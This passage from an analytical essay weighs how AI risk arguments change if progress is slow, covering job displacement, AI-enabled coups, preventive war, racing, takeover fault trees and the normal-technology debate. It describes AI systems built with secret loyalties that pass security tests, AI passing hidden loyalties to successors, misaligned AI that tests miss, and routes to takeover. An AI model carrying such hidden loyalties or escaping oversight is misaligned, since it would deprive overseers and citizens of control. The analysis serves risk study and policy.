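Call centres are an obvious place to look for signs that AI is replacing people. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported in October 2026 that employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. In the workforce data firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, other white-collar work kept growing, which makes a general slump in office work a less likely explanation. Only 10.8 per cent of the workers there who moved to new roles reached better-paid jobs in fields such as technical support and software. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

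In the Philippines, however, contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. The economist JC Punongbayan gives these figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) and notes that growth doesn't rule out displacement, since companies might have hired more people without AI. AI could also be moving jobs between countries. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Fortune that AI makes labour easier to trade across borders by reducing language barriers.

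Broader studies have so far found little effect of AI on employment. According to Punongbayan, in June Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment, and an International Labour Organization review concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited. A Stanford study in August found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 lagged in jobs exposed to AI compared with less exposed jobs, largely because firms were hiring fewer of them. The study presents this as an early description and doesn't claim that AI caused it.

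Even if AI had caused the whole decline in call centre jobs, the figure would mean little. A 2025 study that Punongbayan cites found that AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour. If every call centre made that gain and demand for help did not rise, about 13 per cent of the jobs would go. A fall of 5.3 per cent could therefore come from AI making workers more productive, even if no call centre were close to running without people. At the average pace since the peak, half the jobs would disappear in a little over thirty years, although the latest quarterly fall was the steepest yet.

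Losing a job also doesn't by itself take away a person's political influence. A former call centre worker in Manila can still vote, and the Philippine government still needs people to pay taxes and serve in the army. To track gradual disempowerment itself, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and AI's role in courts and security forces.

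## Power grabs and war, and the effect of believing in acceleration

People could also use AI to take power on purpose. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

Coups have always needed many helpers, and AI could remove the protection that comes from their ability to refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup:

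- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader alone.
- The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, which would pass the army's security tests and later obey whoever planted it.
- A few insiders could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and use it to gather power until they could stage a coup.

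### Which power grabs need a fast-growing lead

A government could build openly loyal forces without rapid progress if it bought machines that can do the work of soldiers, police officers and officials. An army could automate over forty years, replacing people as they retired. At the end, a president who controlled the machines would face as little resistance as if the change had taken four years.

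Such a regime could also last a very long time. Human supporters change their minds, but Forethought points out that a ruler could copy an AI system's values unchanged. AI could help the regime find dissenters by searching surveillance footage.

Slow automation gives parliaments time to write rules. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse and audit their systems for secret loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. An AI soldier that refuses illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a human one, since nobody can bribe it or threaten its family.

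Machines running the same model might all respond to an order in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup needs ten units to obey and each has a 30 per cent chance of refusing. If the units decide independently, all ten obey only about 3 per cent of the time. If they all run the same model, all ten obey 70 per cent of the time. The real difference between human and machine units is smaller, because soldiers watch what other soldiers do and so don't decide independently. It is still a good reason to use several suppliers, however fast AI is improving.

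The danger from secret loyalties depends partly on how fast AI progresses. Inspectors could examine each system for longer if a new one arrived every five years instead of every six months. An AI that did most of the research on its own successors could also pass its loyalty on to them with few people in a position to notice. But a well-hidden loyalty wouldn't be easy to find even if progress were slow. Forethought adds that foreign hackers could take over an automated army even if its builders were honest.

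Exclusive access depends on speed much more because a few months' lead is worth far more when progress is rapid, as it is in a sudden takeover. Forethought describes an extreme version in which a company at the technological frontier builds an automated army from scratch. The company could do this quickly only if robots were already building factories that build more robots.

Similarly, when economic growth speeds up, a small head start becomes a proportionally larger economic advantage, even if every country follows the same path. A country six months ahead of an otherwise identical rival has an economy 1.5 per cent larger if both grow by 3 per cent a year. If output doubles every year, the leader's economy is 41 per cent larger, and if output doubles every three months, it is four times as large.

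A leader could then make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody has yet exploited, such as sites for solar farms on the high seas or, eventually, asteroids. Forethought cites Russia as a precedent. Russia increased its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better military technology than its neighbours. A technological lead can therefore be very valuable, but Russia's expansion took more than three centuries, which suggests that a land grab of this kind depends more on a lasting lead than on rapid progress.

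If AI never sets off a feedback loop, much of the danger from exclusive access disappears, but the danger from loyal forces remains. Slow diffusion would mainly reduce the danger from loyal forces, because armies and ministries would stay human for longer. It would do less to reduce the danger from exclusive access, because a company could use its best systems in secret without anyone else adopting them. Slow experiments might delay robot soldiers. Loyal forces would still be possible even if AI never matched human researchers, because reading citizens' messages and guarding a palace don't require that level of scientific ability.

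### Why a rapid shift in power can start a war

War between rational states is puzzling because it destroys things both sides want. They could in principle agree to the division they expect a war to produce, and share whatever the war would have destroyed. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) discusses two main reasons they may fail to agree. States hide information about their strength and resolve to get a better deal, and they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Political scientists call this lack of trust a commitment problem.

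A commitment problem can lead a declining state to attack while it is still strong. The state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Fearon stresses that it need not expect the rival to attack later. The rival may sincerely promise moderation, but it will have reason to demand more once it can, and there is no world government to enforce the promise.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 points a year. A war would permanently reduce its value to 80 points a year, all of which would go to the winner. The leading state has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so war is worth 48 points a year to it and 32 to its rival. If they stay at peace, they have another 20 points a year to share.

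Now suppose that AI will raise the rival's chance of winning from 40 to 70 per cent within a year. From then on, the rival can expect 56 points a year from fighting and won't accept less, so the leading state can keep at most 44. That is worse than the 48 it expects from fighting now. The rival could compensate by handing over everything this year, but this would give the leading state 52 points more than fighting only once, and it would get 4 points less in every later year. The leading state therefore does better to attack unless it discounts the future by more than about 7.7 per cent a year.

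If the same 30-point shift takes ten years, the rival's chance of winning rises by only 3 points a year. Next year the rival can expect 34.4 points from fighting, which leaves as much as 65.6 for the leading state. Waiting a year weakens the leading state's bargaining position by 2.4 points, while a war would destroy 20, so the leading state has no reason to attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives the general condition. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. If c is the share of the prize that war destroys, and s is the shift in the chance of winning, states that care about the future nearly as much as the present will fight when

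s × (1 − c) > c.

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Shift in one period that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 11 points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 40% | more than 67 points |
| 50% or more | no shift is large enough |

A nuclear war between great powers would probably destroy far more than half of what they were fighting over. On this model they have no reason to fight, however fast the balance of power shifts, as long as each expects the other to retaliate. Rapid progress is most dangerous if it also makes war seem less destructive, as truly effective missile defence would. The political scientist Levy notes that even a limited shift in power can trigger a limited preventive strike. Sabotaging a rival's data centres, for example, would destroy much less than a war, so a smaller shift could make it worthwhile, though the victim might retaliate.

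The leading state in the example ends up with at most 44 points a year whether its decline takes one year or ten, but the slow decline is safer because the rival has ten years to compensate it instead of one. Slow shifts aren't always safe, though. A state that discounted the future by less than about 0.7 per cent a year would attack even if the decline took ten years, and Krainin (2015) likewise finds that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay. The argument still depends on speed, because a tenfold acceleration could give an ordinary government a reason to attack that only an extraordinarily patient one would have in the slow decline.

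States often bargain over sources of military power, such as the Golan Heights, and sudden jumps in power also matter in these cases. According to Powell, an earlier model showed that states can keep making small concessions without fighting as long as each one changes the odds of victory only slightly. The bargaining can break down if the odds jump, for example when one side gains a mountain pass. Advanced chips might fit either case. If each shipment makes the buyer slightly stronger, the two countries can keep adjusting their bargain. If one more shipment might set off an intelligence explosion, the seller has a much stronger reason to refuse, even at the risk of war.

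Powell also describes a cause of war that requires no shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may decide that trying to eliminate the threat would be cheaper in the long run. An AI arms race could create this temptation even if science advanced at its usual pace and neither side was gaining an advantage.

History supports a modest version of the theory. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because they feared Russia's growing military power. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon doubts that preventive reasoning alone caused the war.

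*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) finds that power shifts have only sometimes led to war. Declining authoritarian powers preferred to attack, while declining democracies chose accommodation, defensive alliances or strengthening themselves. The study found no democracy that had started a preventive war. If this pattern holds, a China that expected the United States to pull far ahead would be more worrying than a United States that expected China to do so.

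Rising states can also make themselves less threatening. Fearon points out that they may gain by limiting their new strength or giving some of it away, because this can prevent an attack on them. European powers that won territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. The AI equivalent might be giving other countries access to the best models. Forethought suggests that AI could also help with the commitment problem, for instance if two countries could verifiably restrict their automated armies to obeying a treaty. This would be very useful, but the technology would have to be ready before the dangerous shift in power.

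### When expecting acceleration is enough

A government decides whether to attack on the basis of what it expects to happen. Suppose that the leading state in the example gives a probability b to the shift in power, and otherwise expects the balance to stay as it is. The condition for war becomes

b × s × (1 − c) > c.

With a 30-point shift, the leading state attacks only if it is more than 83 per cent sure that the shift is coming. With a 60-point shift, where AI would make its rival certain to win, it attacks if it is more than 42 per cent sure. An extreme forecast can therefore be more dangerous than a moderate one even if leaders find it much less believable. This assumes that the leading state can't wait. A government that can watch its rival's progress has good reason to delay, but it can't easily monitor decisive work inside a secret laboratory.

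*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the race for superintelligence and argues that the commitment problem contributes to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state achieves it. In Levy's terms, much of this risk would be preventive. Pre-emptors don't want a war but feel they have no choice, while preventers want one now because they expect worse conditions later. The distinction matters for risks that depend on belief, because a government that fears an imminent attack can look for troop movements or missiles being fuelled, while one that fears a rival's superintelligence in three years can rely only on a forecast.

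New technology could also encourage pre-emption by giving a large advantage to whoever strikes first. Powell shows that this works much like a shift in power, because a state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to strike first. If war destroys a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, and striking first changes a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, no peaceful bargain is stable. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare, and that an advantage for the attacker mostly makes other disputes harder to settle. But an AI that could disable a rival's defences in an afternoon might create such a case, even if it had taken the world fifty years to develop.

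Believing in acceleration can cause harm without any war. A company that believes the first firm to automate AI research will win everything has a strong reason to skip three months of safety tests. Even if the automation never comes, the company has put a poorly tested system into hospitals and power grids. Forethought warns that such races reward the most reckless competitors, and that more conscientious ones may lower their standards to keep up.

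Governments have made costly responses to capabilities that their adversaries didn't have. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead, but it still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because of weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. That invasion is also evidence against the claim that democracies don't start preventive wars. Both cases involved other motives, such as domestic politics, so false beliefs only partly explain them.

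Risks that arise from belief in acceleration complicate the test of replacing a speed premise with its opposite. In the invented example given earlier, the risk of catastrophe was 4 per cent if progress was slow. Suppose that 1.5 of those percentage points come from races and attacks that happen only because leaders expect acceleration. If progress is slow, the risk is then 2.5 per cent when everyone knows it is slow, but still 4 per cent when leaders expect it to be fast. Disproving the acceleration claims would therefore reduce the risk only if leaders accepted the proof.

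### Racing and restraint since 2025

Some influential people have used the prospect of self-improving AI as a reason to compete harder. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that because AI can help to build smarter AI, a temporary lead might become a lasting advantage, and that the United States should therefore keep advanced chips from China. Two months later, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that states would sabotage rival AI projects that threatened to dominate them, using methods that could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Their proposal is meant to keep the peace through deterrence, but it also shows how expecting superintelligence leads people to discuss attacks seriously before anyone has built it.

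However, governments can race without expecting an intelligence explosion. The White House's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Sacks signed its introduction weeks before he dismissed the "Doomer narratives". The plan gave more ordinary reasons for racing, such as economic and military benefits and the power to set technical standards. Those reasons would remain even if the acceleration claims were disproved, which is strong evidence that the race depends only partly on belief in acceleration.

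The same belief can also lead people to slow down. Amodei's recent call for every developer to slow down is compatible with his support for chip controls, because a company or country with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind. But a rival government may pay more attention to the attempt to deny it chips than to the offer of restraint.

On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) shows that he was reacting to the prospect of acceleration. After talking to the government's AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI companies, he believed that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact".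 The compact would require that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts can check their work. It would also aim to keep AI from people who would use it for harm.

The day before, the institute had warned Burnham in a letter that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). The institute also noted that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. These facts could lead a government to prepare for an intelligence explosion, even though they don't prove that one is coming.

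This gives limited support to the reply that belief in acceleration can prompt caution. Burnham has proposed an agreement that no other country has yet had to sign, and he is asking companies to be transparent rather than forcing them. Britain is also less likely than the United States or China to win a race for superintelligence, so it gives up less by calling for restraint. Even among leaders who expect equally rapid progress, those who think the winner would control the technology have a reason to race, while those who think it might escape everyone's control have a reason to stop.

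Caution that rests on a forecast can also disappear when the forecast seems to fail, as Sacks's reaction to GPT-5 suggests. A few slow years could end support for the Manchester Compact. Some of the British measures are less vulnerable, because much of the work would be worth doing even if AI never improved again. Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he suspected AI tools had made possible. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the government has also committed another £500 million to testing advanced AI, building cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

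## What remains of the overall risk case if acceleration fails

If AI doesn't compress a century of science into a decade, some arguments for catastrophe fail, while others are barely affected. The effect on each argument also depends on why acceleration fails. In the table below, "defeated" means the conclusion no longer follows, "weakened" means it becomes less likely, "delayed" means roughly the same danger comes later, and "unchanged" means the failure of acceleration makes little difference.

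| Argument | No parity | Slow experiments | No feedback loop | Slow diffusion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by self-improving AI | Defeated | Weakened | Defeated | Weakened | One system has to improve itself far faster than its rivals, but it can do so inside a laboratory |
| Invention of new weapons | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed | Unchanged | Human scientists would probably get there eventually, and attackers needn't wait for businesses to adopt AI |
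| Wider access to existing weapons | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Scientists made the discoveries long ago, and AI only has to help people repeat them |
| Misaligned AI under gradual progress | Weakened | Unchanged | Weakened | Delayed | Slower AI research leaves more time to find faults, but slow biology or physics doesn't |
| Gradual disempowerment | Defeated | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed | AI has to replace people almost everywhere, at whatever pace |
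| Power grab with loyal machines | Unchanged | Delayed | Unchanged | Delayed | Guarding a palace doesn't take a brilliant scientist, but the army has to buy the machines first |
| Power grab through exclusive access | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Unchanged | A short lead is worth less when progress is slow, but a company can use its lead in secret |
| War over a shift in power | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Power shifts more slowly, though leaders who still expect a jump may attack anyway |

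No single way that acceleration could fail defeats every argument. A lack of parity weakens the overall case most, but a president could still seize power with loyal machines, and an amateur could still use a chatbot to help carry out an attack with a known pathogen. Slow experiments are a good reason to doubt the more extreme forecasts about medicine, but they don't defeat any of the arguments in the table.

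The labels don't measure how bad each danger is. The most robust argument, wider access to existing weapons, is weak as an argument for extinction. The label "defeated" applies only to the usual version of an argument. For example, if language models stalled, a small group might still discover the new kind of AI that Byrnes fears.

### How much the total should fall

Suppose that acceleration has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and that the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent with it and 5 per cent without it. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 10 per cent, and ruling out acceleration lowers it to 5 per cent. If the chance is 8 per cent either way, ruling out acceleration doesn't change it. Someone who thinks that developers will never learn to align AI, however long they have, should expect roughly the same risk with or without acceleration.

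How reassuring the refutation is also depends on how likely acceleration seemed beforehand. With the same 15 and 5 per cent:

| Earlier probability of acceleration | Total risk before | Total risk after refutation | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 90% | 14% | 5% | 64% |

If acceleration fails, a person who never expected it should lower their estimate of the overall risk only slightly, because that estimate already assumed little acceleration. Sacks and Russell could both be reasoning correctly about GPT-5 if they started with different estimates of how likely acceleration was.

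The 5 per cent is an average over the different ways acceleration could fail. Suppose the four ways are equally likely, and the risk is 1 per cent if AI never reaches parity, 7 per cent if experiments are slow, and 6 per cent if there is no feedback loop or if diffusion is slow. (Science could still speed up greatly without a feedback loop, so that case has to mean that AI research is too slow for the forecast to come true.) The average is 5 per cent. Proof that AI will never match human researchers would cut the total from 10 per cent to 1, while proof that slow experiments will hold science back would cut it only to 7. These numbers are invented, but the table supports their order. How far the risk estimate should fall therefore depends on which acceleration claim is wrong.

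### One chain or several routes

Engineers use fault trees to show which combinations of failures would cause an accident. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for an AI that seizes control from humanity. Six conditions must all hold:

1. AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
2. Somebody builds an AI that can start this process.
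3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe would be about 26 per cent, but it would be zero if the first condition were false. El Louadi has this picture in mind when he calls the intelligence explosion the foundation of the whole thesis. But the tree covers only AI that improves itself, and Barrett and Baum acknowledge that other AI scenarios could also do great harm.

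Sotala argues that the overall case consists of separate routes, any of which could end badly. In one of his scenarios, a company takes strategic advice from an AI. The AI has no formal power, but its advice has been so good that nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it, and the company grows too powerful for society to stop. This scenario doesn't require an intelligence explosion. He also thinks focusing on one detailed story makes the whole case look weaker than it is, because critics can rightly point out how many details have to come true.

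If the routes to catastrophe were independent, five of them with a 2 per cent chance each would give a total risk of 9.6 per cent. Refuting one of them, even the most famous, would reduce the total only to 7.8 per cent.

The two pictures are compatible because each route is a chain of conditions. Luuk sets out six conditions for a fast catastrophe, and an AI can meet the one about knowledge in more than one way. It may need to invent something, in which case slow physical experiments block it, or it may already know enough, for instance because a destructive system exists behind a weak authorisation check. Slow experiments offer no protection in the second case, and little against a purely digital attack.

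But the routes aren't independent, because they share premises. The most important is parity, and others include the difficulty of aligning AI and people's willingness to hand it power. Suppose that five routes each have a 4 per cent chance if AI reaches parity and no chance otherwise, and that parity has a 50 per cent chance. Each route then has a 2 per cent chance, as before, and the total is 9.2 per cent, almost the same as if they were independent. But learning that AI will never reach parity now reduces all five to zero, and learning that it will reach parity doubles the total. So a critic who wants to refute the whole case with one argument should attack parity rather than the intelligence explosion. Even that wouldn't refute all of it, because two rows of the table don't depend on parity.

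One disaster can also make another more likely, and adding up the risks of separate routes leaves this out. Sotala suggests that a failed attack by an AI could disrupt institutions so badly that they handle the next dangerous project worse.

None of this arithmetic gives a reliable estimate of the total risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for decisions such as where to set a risk threshold. These analyses are more useful for working out which discoveries should change a person's mind.

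### The dispute over normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known argument that the risks are manageable. It argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than twenty years to develop, partly because it was unsafe to let them learn from crashes. The essay also argues that people will stay in control. They can audit and monitor AI systems, limit their permissions and build in automatic cut-offs, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such supervision to become a growing part of most jobs.

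The newsletter AI as Normal Technology says that its economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept either without the other. Its case for safety is mainly that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so doesn't look especially hard.

Some steps in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument do depend on speed. They argue that an AI will have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a robot that steals paperclips when told to hurry would never be allowed to run a factory. This argument holds only if the people adopting AI are patient. They also concede that regulators could act too late if adoption were very rapid. And they think that risks come mostly from using AI rather than developing it. That is reasonable if AI spreads slowly through the economy, but it doesn't cover a takeover that starts inside a laboratory.

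The truth of other steps does not depend on the speed of scientific progress. One is that people working with AI tools can match AI working alone at most important tasks. Another is that defenders have an advantage in catching a deceptive AI, because they can examine its internals and use other AI systems to help.

The AI Futures Project rejects six claims that it finds in the essay: that AI will spread slowly, that its progress faces strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that control is enough without alignment, that policymakers can give "speculative" risks low priority, and that distant risks don't call for preparation. Only the first two are about speed.

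The two sides disagree even about how widely AI is used now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Both figures are old, and they differ mostly because they define use differently.

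The AI Futures Project's better reply is that its scenario needs rapid adoption only by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know their own products well. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their essay gives no reassurance about automated armies or a war over a shift in power.

Real-world feedback would slow AI down much less if AI learned from experience as efficiently as people do. The AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. One reader objected that learners may be adapting skills that evolution gave them, such as balance, so the driving example could overstate how quickly people learn from scratch. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that machines can't become more efficient learners.

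The disagreement about control is mostly about how capable AI will become. The AI Futures Project accepts that control will help while AI is near human level, and that it might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak. However, it compares Narayanan and Kapoor's measures to ordinary computer security, which stops most hackers but wouldn't stop a determined intelligence agency. Spy agencies also have to worry about whether their own staff are loyal, which is an alignment problem.

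Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI won't get far ahead of people who have AI tools of their own. They admit that chess is an exception, since a human playing alongside a computer can hardly do better than follow its advice, but they think few important tasks are like chess. If running a company or fighting a war turned out to be like chess, human supervisors would add little, and slow progress would only postpone the problem.

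In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do virtually everything that the best people can, and that it would not be normal if it reached that point within the decade. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this to happen that soon, because they think such AI would need long experience in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. They have conceded in their newsletter that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts to improve itself.

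The statement's section on safety is more surprising, because everyone agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems will remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that nobody should give them enough power to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism therefore depends on people withholding that power, which competition may make difficult.

Both camps also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 have already proved them wrong about mathematics, so even *AI 2027* was too cautious on this point.

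### If AI stops improving

The most reassuring possibility is that AI research stalls. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI. In a technical plateau, the science is too hard and AI never becomes extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, people ban the research. In the other two, AI does become extremely powerful, but either its goals give it no reason to destroy us (alignment), or we can reliably detect and disable systems whose goals do (oversight).

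A technical plateau would refute the acceleration forecast, but it guarantees survival only if it comes early enough. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. Millions of systems at roughly human level could be enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. They therefore define a technical plateau so that it rules out any AI strong enough to destroy humanity, either on its own or when used by terrorists. If AI stalled next year at the level of a very good human researcher, Amodei's most dramatic forecasts might fail, but AI might still be strong enough to destroy humanity.

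The plateau also has to last. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, over which a barrier that took a century to overcome would only be a delay. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that planning so far ahead is futile, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for computers. The AI Futures Project replies that a problem fifty years away is a problem for our children. Both positions are reasonable, since we can start early on work such as basic research without pretending to know what the world will look like in 2150.

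Small risks add up over thousands of years. If oversight had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing catastrophically each year, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand years would be 63 per cent. This argument hardly depends on how fast AI progresses, but it does require the yearly risk to stay constant. If people learned from experience and halved the yearly risk every century, the total probability would never exceed about 18 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve so steadily, because each new ability may bring a dangerous period before defences catch up.

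"AI Survival Stories" estimates the probability of doom by multiplying the chances that each of its four survival stories fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of success, the probability of doom is 6.25 per cent. It is about 66 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance of success, and 0.01 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. The paper concludes that dismissing the risk requires high confidence in at least some of the stories.

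That conclusion is right, but "50 per cent each" is less neutral than it looks, because the estimate depends on how many survival stories are counted. A fifth story with even odds would halve it. Barrett and Baum's six conditions at 50 per cent each would give 1.6 per cent, a quarter of the original estimate. The method is better for checking what a person's beliefs imply than for deciding what to believe.

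### What experts expect

Surveys don't settle whether acceleration will happen. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, the typical respondent expected acceleration eventually but not immediately, and respondents disagreed widely about the argument for an intelligence explosion.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a more recent panel when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answers were surprisingly late, at 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Amodei, by contrast, expects "powerful AI" within a year or two.

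The gap is smaller than it looks, because an AI could transform research long before it outperformed most professionals in every office job. Todd also scored both groups' earlier forecasts and found them too cautious. Still, the panel's forecasts are evidence that acceleration in the next few years is far from certain, though they are weaker evidence about how fast AI will improve afterwards.

Agreement on timing wouldn't end the argument about catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* used AI models to compare what optimists and pessimists said on the Lex Fridman podcast. In the debate about existential risk, about 26 per cent of the underlying disagreements were about forecasts, about 40 per cent were about what causes what, and only 11 per cent were about values.

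For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four of their other disagreements follow from that one. But they also disagree about whether friendly AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and slow progress wouldn't settle that. Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

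### Hype and modest probabilities

Some critics think the main premise of writing on AI risk comes from AI companies' advertising. In their view, even a warning that AI might destroy the world helps these companies by making their products sound more impressive.

The AI Futures Project supports its expectation of a self-improvement loop partly by quoting Sam Altman on how useful AI is for AI research. Public forecasts often rely on exam results, which make AI look more capable than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor note that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but this showed very little about whether it could practise law. They also describe a forecasting question about "human-machine intelligence parity" that was actually about exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

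The forecasters' own record is better evidence. Between April and November 2025, three *AI 2027* forecasters moved their median dates for human-level AI, one from 2028 to 2030, one from 2031 to 2035 and one from 2031 to 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for 2026 were eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has conceded. The errors about society matter because an argument for catastrophe depends on predictions about what people and institutions will do as well as what AI will be able to do.

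The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the AI companies. I. J. Good wrote about it in the 1960s, half a century before OpenAI was founded, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also predates OpenAI. The companies probably took some of their ideas from this earlier work. Their leaders' forecasts also did fairly well in Todd's scoring.

The criticism also has less force against people who consider acceleration possible rather than certain. In March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted two groups of people thinking about COVID-19: "growthers", who extrapolated the rapid spread in Wuhan, and "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world rarely changes so fast. The AI Futures Project argues that governments should have prepared for a pandemic before they were sure of one, and that people who dismiss speculative risks treat deep uncertainty as proof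 of safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that estimates of AI risk have no solid foundation. There are no past AI takeovers to count, as insurers count car accidents, and the estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They call a risk speculative if further research might show it to be zero, as happened with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then ruled that out. The AI Futures Project points out that forecasters also disagree enormously about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider speculative. The asteroid example also seems to support the AI Futures Project, because astronomers took the 2 per cent estimate seriously and kept measuring until they knew more.

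A modest probability of acceleration can justify preparation, but it doesn't justify every measure. Suppose that acceleration has only a 10 per cent chance, and that a policy would cut the risk of catastrophe in that case from 15 to 10 per cent. This lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, which is a lot if the catastrophe would kill everyone. But if the policy raised the risk by more than about 0.56 percentage points in the other 90 per cent of cases, it would do more harm than good.

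Precautions against rapid progress could increase risk if progress turns out to be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone relying on the same vulnerable systems. The argument that even a low probability of rapid progress justifies precautions is strongest for measures that are cheap or useful anyway, and weakest for those that make a slower future more dangerous.

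### Policies for either speed

Many of the most useful policies don't depend on who is right. The joint statement supports independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and rules requiring leading developers to disclose their safety measures. Narayanan and Kapoor add early-warning systems and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. Better cyber defences and stricter screening of orders for genetic material would also help, whatever the pace of progress.

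Limiting what AI systems may do also makes sense whether or not scientific progress accelerates. In Luuk's simulations of fast digital work, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times faster than an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times faster when some steps required slow authorisation. The simulated agent couldn't trick anyone into approving its requests, so real checks would probably work less well against a very persuasive AI. They would still help against ordinary faults and human plotters.

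Diplomacy is also worthwhile at either speed. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can keep meaningful influence alongside AI only if rival powers maintain enough stability to build the necessary institutions. Rival powers could lose that stability in a slow arms race as well as a fast one.

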